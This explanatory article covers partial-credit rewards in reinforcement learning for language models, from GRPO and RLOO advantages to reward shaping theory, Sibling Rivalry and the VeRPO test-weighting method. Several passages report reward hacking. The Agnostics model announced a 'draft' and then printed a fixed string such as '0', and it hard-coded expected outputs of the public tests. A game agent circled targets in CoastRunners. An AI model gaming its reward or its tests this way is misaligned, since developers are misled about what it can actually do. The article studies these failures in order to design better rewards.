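# Partial credit that keeps language models from learning full solutions

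## Partial credit and full solutions in training language models

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a problem, an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. On hard problems, the model may almost never find a full solution, which is an attempt that meets every requirement. Developers therefore often give the algorithm something to learn from by adding partial credit, which is any reward above the minimum for an attempt that falls short of a full solution. But partial credit can lead to a partial-credit plateau, a stretch of training in which partial scores are high or rising while the rate of full solutions stays flat.

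Suppose a programming problem has ten unit tests, each of which checks the program's output on one input, and seven of the inputs are easy cases. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a short program that handles only the easy cases earns 0.7 every time. The general algorithm could pass all ten tests, but the model can't yet write it reliably. If its attempts work one time in twenty and otherwise crash and earn 0, their average reward is 0.05. They would have to work more than seven times in ten to earn more than the short program. If only full solutions earned a reward, attempts at the general algorithm would still average 0.05, but the short program would earn 0.

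A model trained on the share of tests passed may eventually learn the general algorithm, or it may keep solving only the seven easy cases. If it stays at the easy cases, the cause could be the reward, the learning algorithm, or a lack of ability. Most of the controlled experiments on these questions date from 2025 and 2026 and use models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to much larger systems.

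### From a score to a change in the model

Researchers call the model under training the policy. Given a problem $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network. A rollout is one sampled attempt, from prompt to final answer, and the reward is the number that the rollout earns. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define the two rewards at issue for a problem with $K$ tests. With $s_k(y) = 1$ if program $y$ passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails, the pass-rate reward is

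$$R_{\text{pass}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y),$$

and the outcome-only reward, also called binary reward, is

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R_{\text{pass}}(x,y) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Either way the algorithm receives a bare number, with no hint of how to write a better program. Policy-gradient methods work from that number alone. For each rollout they compute the direction in which to shift $\theta$ so that this particular answer becomes more probable, and they multiply that direction by a measure of how good the answer was:

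$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A positive multiplier makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

The multiplier $A$ is the advantage, which is the rollout's score minus a baseline. Training could use the raw reward instead, but then a score of 0.7 would make an answer more likely on every problem, including those where 0.7 is a poor result. Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise. If the baseline does not depend on the rollout being scored, subtracting it also leaves the average direction of the update unchanged.

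A cheap way to get a baseline is to sample several rollouts on the same problem and compare them with one another. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, made the case for doing this in language models with a method called REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO. Each of the $N$ rollouts, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, has the average of the others as its baseline:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

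Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is popular for reasoning tasks and appears in most of the experiments on partial credit. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, plus a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}.$$

The RLOO advantage equals $(r_i - \mu) \cdot N/(N-1)$, so RLOO and GRPO always encourage the same rollouts. Their advantages differ in scale because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which also enlarges small differences in reward. In their usual form, both methods give every token of a rollout the same advantage, so a program with seven correct branches and one broken one is encouraged or discouraged as a whole.

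### Four failed attempts

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the ten-test problem and none is a full solution. Two are versions of the short program for the easy cases, one handles only two inputs, and one tries to implement the general algorithm but crashes.

| Rollout | Tests passed | Outcome-only reward | Advantage (GRPO or RLOO) | Pass-rate reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
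| Easy cases, version A | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.97 | +0.40 |
| Easy cases, version B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.97 | +0.40 |
| Two cases only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.65 | −0.27 |
| General algorithm, crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.30 | −0.53 |

Under outcome-only reward, all four rollouts earn 0, so the group's mean and standard deviation are both 0. *ExTra* (2026) describes the standard convention for this case, which is to set the advantage to zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, and the policy changes only if the training objective contains another term, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model.

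Under pass-rate reward, the same four failures receive different rewards, so the update has a direction. This is why developers use partial credit. Rewards also vary within groups in practice. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pass-rate reward with 16 rollouts per problem. Among the groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% contained three or more different rewards, and 47.2% of the rollouts in those groups scored strictly between 0 and 1.

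The last row of the table is worrying. The crashed attempt at the general algorithm loses the most probability, although it is the only one of the four that could grow into a full solution, while the two dead ends become more likely. *CoRPO* (2025) states the general condition that, with a group-mean baseline, a failed attempt gains probability whenever it scores above the group's average, which happens often early in training and on difficult tasks. The paper treats this as a defect and requires that a failed attempt never receive a positive advantage. That requirement is debatable. Raising the probability of the seven-test program is what partial credit is for if the program is a stage on the way to the complete one, but a mistake if it is a dead end, and the rewards in the table are the same in both cases.

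### How often the signal disappears

A group of rollouts on one problem is all-fail if none of them is a full solution. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $N$ independent rollouts is all-fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. At $p = 0.05$, 81% of groups of four and 44% of groups of sixteen are all-fail.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, counted such groups while training Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on grade-school mathematics problems with outcome-only reward and groups of four. Of 800 logged groups, 54.75% were all-fail and another 14.5% were all correct, which is just as useless to the algorithm because the rewards are again equal. These figures come from a single run with unusually small groups. After 200 training steps, accuracy on the test problems averaged 28.4% with groups of four, barely above the initial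 25.5%, but 81.7% with groups of eight.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between performance and the share of all-fail problems across the checkpoints of two GRPO variants. This does not show that all-fail problems lower performance, since a weaker model will also fail more problems. A common engineering response is to discard the rollouts from all-fail problems. *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling problems and filters out those on which the rollouts all fail or all succeed, until the batch is full. Each update then carries a signal, and training reached the same performance faster, but the policy still learns nothing from the problems it never solves.

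The zero update comes from the baseline as well as the reward. Nie and colleagues replaced the group mean with a fixed reference, $A = 2r - 1$, so that every full solution receives +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. When every answer in a group fails, the update then makes all of them less likely. Accuracy rose to 73.8% with groups of four and 85.8% with groups of eight. So a model can learn from failures even with outcome-only reward.

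Nie and colleagues prove that the average update from all-fail groups is proportional to $(1-p)^{N-1}\,\nabla_\theta p$, where $p$ is the probability of a full solution and $N$ is the group size. The gradient of $p$ generally shrinks along with $p$, because answers that the policy rarely gives contribute little to it. If full solutions are uncommon but still occur, a fixed reference or a larger group can provide much of the benefit of partial credit. But neither helps much on problems where the policy almost never produces a full solution, so the case for partial credit is strongest there.

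### Counting full solutions

A rising average reward can mean more full solutions or only better partial scores, so researchers need a separate measure that ignores partial credit. The usual one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is a full solution. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives the standard way to estimate it. Sample $n \geq k$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ that pass every test, and compute

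$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all failures. With 16 attempts of which one is correct, pass@1 is 1/16 and pass@4 is 1/4. The more obvious formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, gives about 0.23 for the second figure, and on average it comes out too low.

Pass@$k$ can be much higher for large $k$ than for small $k$. The 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of hand-written programming problems with one attempt at each and 72.3% with a hundred. In the fixed-reference runs of Nie and colleagues, training raised pass@1 by 11.9 percentage points but pass@100 by only 2.2, which suggests that the model mostly learned to solve more often the problems it could already solve occasionally.

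The Codex paper also chose between full and partial scoring, but for evaluation rather than training. An earlier benchmark of competition problems had reported the share of unit tests passed alongside the share of problems solved, because models solved so few problems that the share solved was too noisy to compare them. The Codex paper counted only complete solutions. In an evaluation, partial credit can only mislead readers, because the model does not learn from the score.

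### The forms partial credit takes

In the running example, partial credit is the share of unit tests passed. Instruction-following tasks can use a similar reward, where a response must satisfy several constraints and gets some credit for each. In one set of experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and gave a reward of 0.5 for each one satisfied. Tests and constraints both apply to the finished answer and produce one score for the whole rollout. Developers sometimes get this kind of graded score from a second language model acting as a judge, even on tasks where the answer is plainly right or wrong.

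Other forms of partial credit reward intermediate steps. In mathematics, a process reward model is trained to score the steps of a solution, and can give credit for each step it scores as correct. In one version of GRPO, the advantage of a token is the sum of the normalised step rewards from that point onwards, so training can make some parts of a rollout more likely and other parts of the same rollout less likely. Developers can also reward subgoals when training agents, which are models that carry out long tasks through many actions. An agent asked to repair a fault in a large program might earn some reward for reproducing the fault and additional reward for finding the file that causes it.

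These rewards differ in how they relate to the full solution. Finding the right file is normally part of repairing the fault, and starting with a verb rarely makes a second constraint harder to meet. But a correct step in a proof may not help complete it, and a program can pass seven tests using a method that will never pass the eighth.

### Views of the cause and the remedy

Researchers disagree on why partial credit sometimes stalls learning and on how to fix it. One view is that easy tests or steps earn too much reward compared with the hard ones that separate a partial answer from a full one. In experiments by Li and colleagues, pass-rate reward did not reliably beat outcome-only reward, which supports dropping partial credit altogether. A more moderate proposal is to use partial credit early in training and withdraw it once full solutions begin to appear. Other researchers would keep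 intermediate rewards throughout training but base them on how much a step advances the attempt towards a full solution, rather than on whether the step is correct. The learning algorithm can also contribute to a stall. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that if the best answer starts out improbable enough, training can shift probability towards mediocre answers and stay near them for an arbitrarily long time.

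## How shaped rewards misled earlier reinforcement learning agents

Partial credit for language models is a recent form of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide an agent's learning towards a goal it rarely reaches. Researchers have shaped rewards for simulated vehicles and game-playing agents since the 1990s, and some of those agents learned to collect the intermediate rewards without reaching the goal. In some cases, the wrong behaviour earned more reward than the right one. In others, reaching the goal would have earned the most reward, but the agent stopped improving before it learned how.

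### The bicycle and the boat

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The agent fell about 500 times before it learned to balance, with a punishment for each fall as its only feedback, according to *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), an article for a Danish magazine. To teach it to ride to the goal, the researchers added a reward for driving towards it. The agent then rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes the researchers' explanation that they "did not punish it for driving away". The agent earned a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no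 penalty on the rest.

Klassen reduces the problem to a short track on which every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. An agent that keeps doing this eventually earns more than it could by finishing.

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each turn so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its average score was still 20% above that of human players, and higher than it could have earned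 by completing the course normally.

The targets were part of the game's own scoring. OpenAI's researchers had not added them to guide learning, and had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. Google DeepMind (2020) nevertheless describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

In the boat race and on Klassen's track, circling gets more reward than finishing, so a better learning algorithm would only make the agent circle more reliably. Pass-rate reward doesn't have this flaw, because each unit test counts only once and no program can score higher than one that passes them all.

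### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additional rewards are safe. Their method gives every state $s$, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number $\Phi(s)$ called its potential. When action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives the additional reward

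$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On Klassen's track, the potential could rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A move forward would still earn 3 extra, but a move back would now cost 3 extra. Going forward and back would then cost 2 in total, exactly as it did before the shaping.

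According to the theorem, a policy is optimal with $F$ added exactly when it is optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any other form of $F$, there is some environment and some reward for which no policy that is optimal with $F$ is optimal without it, as Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) restate the result in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular task, but someone has to check that for each task.

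A path of three steps shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the agent starts in $s_0$, passes through $s_1$ and $s_2$, and ends in $s_3$. The shaping rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials of $s_1$ and $s_2$ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because it has not acted yet. If the potential at the end is zero, shaping adds the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every path from $s_0$, so the best path stays the best. When actions have random results, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the long-run value of every action available in state $s$, so the actions keep the same ranking. It also subtracts the same amount from the value of every policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

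### Why a failed attempt must keep nothing

The remaining term, $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)$, depends on where the attempt ends, which the agent can influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping and no discounting, the good ending totals 110 and the worthless one 1,000. The agent prefers the worthless ending whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99.

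Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in the state where an attempt stops, even if it stops only because time ran out. The same state can keep its normal potential in attempts that continue past it. Without discounting, any value would work if it were the same for every ending. With discounting, a value other than zero would make the total shaping reward depend on how long the attempt lasted.

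For an agent that writes code, the potential could be the share of tests its program passes. Suppose the first edit raises the share from 0 to 0.3, the second raises it to 0.7, and the agent then gives up and submits the program. Without discounting, the shaping rewards are +0.3, +0.4 and −0.7, which add up to zero. If the agent instead completes the program in the third step and submits it, the shaping reward for that step is still −0.7, so the total is just the outcome-only reward of 1. The shaping rewards encourage the agent after each improvement but add nothing to its total, whether it succeeds or fails.

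Under pass-rate reward, the unfinished program keeps its 0.7, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. The policy with the highest average reward may or may not also produce the most full solutions, depending on the problem.

### The speed and path of learning

The theorem is about which policies are best, so a learning algorithm may still take a long time to find one. According to teaching slides from Brown University (2024), a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. An unchanged optimal policy helps little if training stops before the agent has recovered.

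In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares two learners that estimate the value of each action. One receives potential-based shaping, and the other receives no shaping but starts with the potential already included in its estimates. Both make the same updates. The potential therefore works as a first guess about which states are promising. A good guess saves time, but the learner has to correct a bad one through experience.

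The ideal guess would be each state's true value under the best policy, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so designers have to approximate them. For a grid on which moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the remaining distance divided by 0.8. For a harder grid, where the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, they used a potential that rose with every flag. Designers can therefore reward subgoals without changing the best policy, provided that the agent loses the potential it has gained at the end.

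### A wall between the agent and the goal

Distance to the goal is a tempting reward because it requires no knowledge of the task beyond the goal itself. Let $s$ be the agent's final position, $g$ the goal and $d$ the distance between two points. An attempt that ends within a small distance $\delta$ of the goal counts as arriving and earns 1. Any other attempt earns

$$\tilde r = -d(s,g),$$

so a failure scores better the closer it ends to the goal. Now put a wall in the way. An agent that stops against the wall, 2 metres from the goal, scores −2. To get round the wall it would first have to walk to an opening 10 metres from the goal. Stopping halfway there might score −5, and stopping at the opening scores −10. Only an attempt that goes all the way round earns 1.

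Stopping at the wall is a local optimum. Reaching the goal would earn the highest reward, but every small change to the agent's policy lowers its reward, so the agent doesn't learn to get there. The boat failed for a different reason, since finishing the race would have lowered its score.

Using distance as a potential that is set to zero at the end of every attempt would remove this local optimum. But every failed attempt would then have the same total reward, and an algorithm that compares only totals could learn nothing from comparing them. Hlynsson and Wiskott propose measuring distance by the number of actions the agent still needs to reach the goal. A position beside the wall is then far from the goal, and walking to the opening counts as progress. They trained a network to estimate this number from the rewards in early attempts and used its output as a potential, which helped in the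 largest of their test environments.

### Using a second attempt to find the trap

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (*Keeping Your Distance*, 2019) kept the straight-line distance reward and tried to make the local optimum unstable. In the maze above, a designer could mark the spot at the wall as an "anti-goal" and reward the agent for staying away from it. In most tasks nobody knows in advance where the local optimum is, so their method, Sibling Rivalry, estimates it from the agent's behaviour.

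The agent makes two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. Training on distance makes the attempt that ended closer more likely and the other one less likely, so the end point of the closer attempt shows where the policy is heading. Early in training, that is usually the local optimum. Each attempt then takes the other's end point as its anti-goal $\bar g$. Arriving still earns 1, but a failed attempt now earns

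$$r' = \min\{0,\; d(s,\bar g) - d(s,g)\},$$

so ending far from the anti-goal makes up for some of the remaining distance to the goal, though a failure never earns more than 0.

Suppose the closer attempt stops at the wall. If its partner stops 1 metre behind it, 3 metres from the goal, the partner scores −3 + 1 = −2. If the partner instead heads for the opening and stops 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from the first attempt, it scores −5 + 4 = −1. Under the plain distance reward, the partner would have scored higher by stopping behind the first attempt, with −3 against −5.

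The closer attempt can still score well under the new formula, so the method also leaves it out of the update unless it reached the goal or the two attempts ended within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of each other. As the agent learns to reach the goal, the anti-goal moves there too. The two distances in the formula then cancel and failures score about 0, so the shaped reward becomes outcome-only reward without a manual schedule.

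Trott and colleagues first tested Sibling Rivalry in a maze whose walls the agent could not see. With the plain distance reward, the agent settled in a corridor at the top and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. With Sibling Rivalry, it reached the goal in all five. Hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the place the agent reached as the goal, succeeded in one run. In a second maze, where the agent controlled a simulated four-legged body, the plain distance reward failed again and Sibling Rivalry worked. An agent with a curiosity bonus for surprising situations found the goal in two of five runs.

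In another experiment, the agent moved around a 13 × 13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a target picture, with the number of wrong pixels as the distance. It could finish without ever making the picture worse. But early in training its behaviour was close to random, and switching on a random pixel usually increased the number of errors. The agent quickly learned to stop switching pixels and made no further progress. The same thing happened in a building task in the video game Minecraft, where the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry prevented both failures, although the researchers did not compare it in detail with other methods in Minecraft.

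If $\epsilon$ is too low, the agent discards too many of its better attempts and wanders, while a value that is too high lets it return to the same corridor. The range of workable values shrinks as straight-line distance becomes a worse guide to the real route. Hlynsson and Wiskott object that anti-goals can create new local optima, so the method does not guarantee a solution.

### From mazes to language models

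A model trained with pass-rate reward normally submits a complete program before it receives any reward. The whole program works like a single action, so the model can't revisit a subgoal to collect the same reward twice. Unlike the maze agent, which must walk around the wall, the model also doesn't have to go through a series of edits that each pass fewer tests before it reaches the general algorithm. If one of its samples happens to be a full solution, the update can directly make that solution more likely.

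Pretraining makes such lucky samples more common, because a language model has already learned from a great deal of text and code, while the agents in the mazes started with almost random behaviour. But where full solutions remain very rare, the pixel experiment is a close parallel. Switching pixels was necessary for success and scored badly only because the agent was not yet good at it. The general algorithm is also necessary for a full solution, and the crashed attempt at it scores badly only because the model cannot yet write it correctly. Pass-rate reward therefore makes such attempts less likely.

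Potential-based shaping works poorly with group-based advantages. All rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so the shaping adds the same constant, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to each rollout's total. GRPO and RLOO then subtract a baseline that contains the same constant, which leaves the advantages the same as without shaping. A group in which every rollout fails produces no update under outcome-only reward, and it would still produce none with this shaping. So when a method gives each rollout a single total score, partial credit can help with all-fail groups only by giving up the theorem's guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover versions of GRPO that normalise the reward of each step, because subtracting an average from every step generally makes the total depend on the number of steps.

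A GRPO group is also a set of sibling rollouts, but GRPO uses them in nearly the opposite way. It gives the largest advantage to the highest-scoring failure in the group, which Sibling Rivalry would often exclude from the update as a sign of the trap. Applying Sibling Rivalry to programs would require a way to measure the distance between them, such as counting the tests on which their results differ. Trott and colleagues tested Sibling Rivalry only on navigation, pixel and building tasks.

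## The view that partial credit is weighted wrongly

In the ten-test example, the short program for the easy cases gets a higher average reward than attempts at the general algorithm, which rarely work. On this view, learning plateaus because the partial answer is rewarded more. The remedy is to reduce the reward for partial answers in general, or to reduce it for the easy parts of a problem and increase it for the hard ones.

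### When a safe answer pays more than a full attempt

Suppose the model can give a safe partial answer that always earns $s$. It can also attempt a full solution, which earns 1 with probability $p$ and $f$ when it fails. The attempt earns $p + (1-p)f$ on average, which is more than $s$ only if

$$p > \frac{s-f}{1-f}.$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A model whose attempts succeed 40% of the time earns 0.46 on average by attempting a full solution and 0.6 by giving the safe answer. Suppose all partial credit is multiplied by 0.2 and the reward for a full solution stays at 1. The safe answer then earns 0.12, a failed attempt earns 0.02, and the threshold drops to 0.10/0.98, or about 0.10. The same model now earns 0.41 on average by attempting a full solution and 0.12 by giving the safe answer.

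The threshold also drops if failed attempts earn more. If the safe answer still earns 0.6 but a failed attempt earns 0.5, attempting the full solution has the higher expected reward once its success rate exceeds 0.2. So a designer can lower the threshold by shrinking all partial credit, or by moving it from the parts that a safe answer covers to the parts that only a serious attempt reaches.

The formula leaves out the value of practice. Below the threshold, the model makes fewer of the attempts that could raise $p$, much as the agent in the pixel task stopped switching pixels.

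Shrinking partial credit also has less effect under GRPO than the formula suggests. In an all-fail group every reward is partial credit, and because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, multiplying all the rewards by 0.2 leaves the advantages unchanged. The safe answer gains as much probability as before. The change matters only when the group contains a full solution. For example, if four rollouts have rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 1, scaling the partial credit moves the advantage of each of the two safe answers from +0.08 to −0.49. Under RLOO, scaling also shrinks the update from all-fail groups to a fifth of its size.

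### Paying for programs that run

Even a small amount of partial credit can be too much. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write programs in languages that are rare in training data. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve competition problems in the scripting language Lua. A program earned 1 if it passed every test, and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong output, however many tests it passed.

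The average reward from partial credit rose faster than the average reward from full solutions. In the training samples the researchers inspected, the model often claimed to be writing a "draft" and then produced a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

| Training reward | New benchmark (% solved) | Held-out training-type problems (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Full solutions only | 23.00 | 24.76 |
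| With partial credit, run 1 | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With partial credit, run 2 | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The second column of scores, for the held-out problems, is the stronger evidence. Two more runs that rewarded only full solutions, at the same settings, scored 19.87 and 21.58 on the benchmark, so the benchmark scores of the two rewards overlap. On the held-out problems, scores were 9 to 11 percentage points lower with partial credit, although the comparison is with a single run.

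The result is unsurprising given the threshold formula. Printing "0" earns 0.2 every time. If a serious attempt earned nothing when it failed, it would have to succeed more than 20% of the time to earn more on average. If half of the failures ran without an error and also earned 0.2, the threshold would still be 11%. Before training, the model solved about 11% of the Lua problems in the benchmark, and that average includes problems it was far less likely to solve.

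Less partial credit would have lowered the threshold, but the trainer used GRPO, which normalizes rewards within each group. In a group with no full solutions, programs that ran would have had the same advantage over programs that crashed whether they received 0.2 or 0.002. The experiment therefore also supports a stronger complaint, that the partial credit rewarded the wrong thing. Although every full solution has to run, a program can run without attempting the problem.

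Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which the model can see in the problem statement. The model learned to copy the expected outputs into its program. They dropped partial credit and kept outcome-only reward. This was enough to train the same model in Fortran, even though only 0.09% of its Fortran attempts succeeded before training.

### Why counting tests favours the easy ones

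Unit tests are harder to pass with a fixed string, but pass-rate reward gives every test the same weight, and most tests in a typical suite are easy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Binary*, using Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of competition problems. They counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. Before training, 53% of the problems had suites in which over 90% of the tests were easy. In two other collections, the figures were 58% and 57%. The share of easy tests grew during training, as many tests of medium difficulty became easy too.

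If a suite has ninety easy tests and ten hard ones, a program that passes only the easy tests scores 0.9. An attempt at the full solution that crashes when it fails must therefore succeed more than 90% of the time to have a higher expected score. That threshold results from how many similar tests the problem setters happened to write, not from a deliberate choice.

Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias and trace it to the baseline, which is the group's mean reward. Let $z_{ik}$ be 1 if rollout $i$ passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails, let $w_k$ be the test's weight, and let $\rho_k$ be the share of the group's rollouts that pass it. The rollout's reward is $\sum_k w_k z_{ik}$, and the group's mean reward is $\sum_k w_k \rho_k$. Easy tests are numerous and have a high $\rho_k$, so they supply most of the mean. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on how much more the easy tests contribute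 to the mean than the hard tests do, and conclude that a rollout beats the mean mainly by passing more easy tests than the others in its group.

The proof doesn't quite establish that conclusion, because a high baseline is harmless on its own. Subtracting the mean from the reward gives

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,(z_{ik} - \rho_k).$$

A test that every program passes has $\rho_k = 1$ and adds zero to every advantage, however heavily it counts in the baseline. Easy tests distort the update only when some programs fail them. A program that tries the general algorithm but has a bug may fail many easy tests at once, since one bug can break many similar tests. It loses a little on each, and the total can outweigh what it gains on a hard test.

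### Reweighting the tests for every group

Wang and colleagues propose Verifiable Dense Reward Policy Optimization (VeRPO), which recalculates the weight of each test from the current group of rollouts. Suppose a suite has eight easy tests and two hard ones, and none of ten rollouts passes every test. Eight of the rollouts are short programs that pass all the easy tests and neither hard one. The other two are programs A and B. Program A passes five easy tests and one hard test. Program B passes the three easy tests that A fails and the other hard test.

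The method starts with each test's pass rate $\rho$ within the group. Nine of the ten programs pass any given easy test, so $\rho = 0.9$, and one of the ten passes any given hard test, so $\rho = 0.1$.

Each test then gets a weight that falls as its pass rate rises,

$$w_k = e^{-\alpha \rho_k},$$

with $\alpha = 2$ in the experiments. An easy test has a weight of 0.165 and a hard test 0.819, about five times as much.

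This still lets a large number of easy tests outvote a few hard ones, so VeRPO also divides each weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate. To count them, it uses a smooth curve instead of fixed categories:

$$\hat N_k = \sum_{j} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\rho_k - \rho_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A test with the same pass rate adds 1 to the count, and a test with a very different pass rate adds almost nothing. The width $\sigma$ determines how close two pass rates must be to count as similar. In their worked cases, Wang and colleagues set it to half the standard deviation of the suite's pass rates, which is 0.16 here. The count is then 8 for each easy test and 2 for each hard one. The final weights are 0.165/8, or 0.021, and 0.819/2, or 0.41, so one hard test is now worth about twenty easy ones. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

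The table gives each program's reward minus the group's mean. VeRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Easy tests passed | Hard tests passed | Advantage, equal weights | Advantage, difficulty weights | Advantage, density-corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight short programs | 8 | 0 | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Program A | 5 | 1 | −0.14 | +0.29 | +0.28 |
| Program B | 3 | 1 | −0.34 | −0.04 | +0.24 |

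With equal weights, training makes the short programs more likely and programs A and B less likely. Difficulty weights prevent the drop for program A, and the density correction prevents it for program B as well.

The correction matters more in a larger test suite. Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 easy tests, each with a pass rate of 0.95, and one hard test with a pass rate of 0.2. A program passes the hard test and 90 of the easy ones. With difficulty weights alone, it gains 0.54 on the hard test but loses 0.75 for passing five fewer easy tests than average, so its advantage is −0.21. With the density correction, its advantage is +0.53.

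VeRPO then adds a separate reward for full solutions. This reward is 1, multiplied by 0.95 for each attempt the model used, and its baseline is its own group mean. VeRPO adds the two advantages. In the group above, the second advantage is zero because every program fails.

If one of the eight short programs were a full solution instead, the pass rate of the hard tests would rise to 0.2 and their weights would fall. Adding both advantages would give the full solution about +1.41, program A +0.06, program B +0.02 and each remaining short program −0.21. Training would then concentrate on the full solution.

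When the model submits only one program per problem, adding the advantages is the same as adding the two rewards, so the threshold formula still applies if the total reward for a full solution replaces the 1. With the weights from the all-fail group, a short program earns 0.165 and a full solution would earn about 1.93. If failed attempts at a full solution crash, attempting one would earn more on average than the short program once the success rate exceeds about 9%, compared with 80% under pass-rate reward.

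But the weights don't help crashed attempts, because a program that passes no tests earns zero under any weighting. A test that no program in the group passes adds nothing to any reward, so the weights help only after some attempt has passed a hard test. In the earlier example of four failed attempts, where the general algorithm crashed and none passed the three hard tests, VeRPO would still make the crashed attempt less likely.

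The density correction also relies on the assumption that passing a hard test shows progress. If a problem has yes-or-no answers, a program that always prints "no" could pass a hard test by luck and earn a large reward under the correction.

### How much VeRPO gained

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 TACO problems, with ten rollouts per problem. The model either submitted a single program or had up to four attempts, seeing the test results after each. With single programs, VeRPO beat GRPO with outcome-only reward by an average of 1.26 percentage points across six benchmarks. With several attempts, the average gain was 3.12 points, and the gain on problems from the competition site Codeforces was 8.83. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 3.53 points on average.

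The single-program gain is small enough that it needs repeated runs to confirm it. The three *Agnostics* runs with the same settings and outcome-only reward differed by about 3 points on one benchmark, although an average over six benchmarks should vary less. The Codeforces gain is much larger than that 3-point difference.

Under outcome-only reward, 60% to 70% of groups typically produced no update, but under VeRPO the share stayed below 25% for most of training. VeRPO's extra calculation took a tenth of a second per training step. A separate reward model that scored programs without running them also gave graded rewards, but with several attempts per problem, training with it collapsed after about 190 steps.

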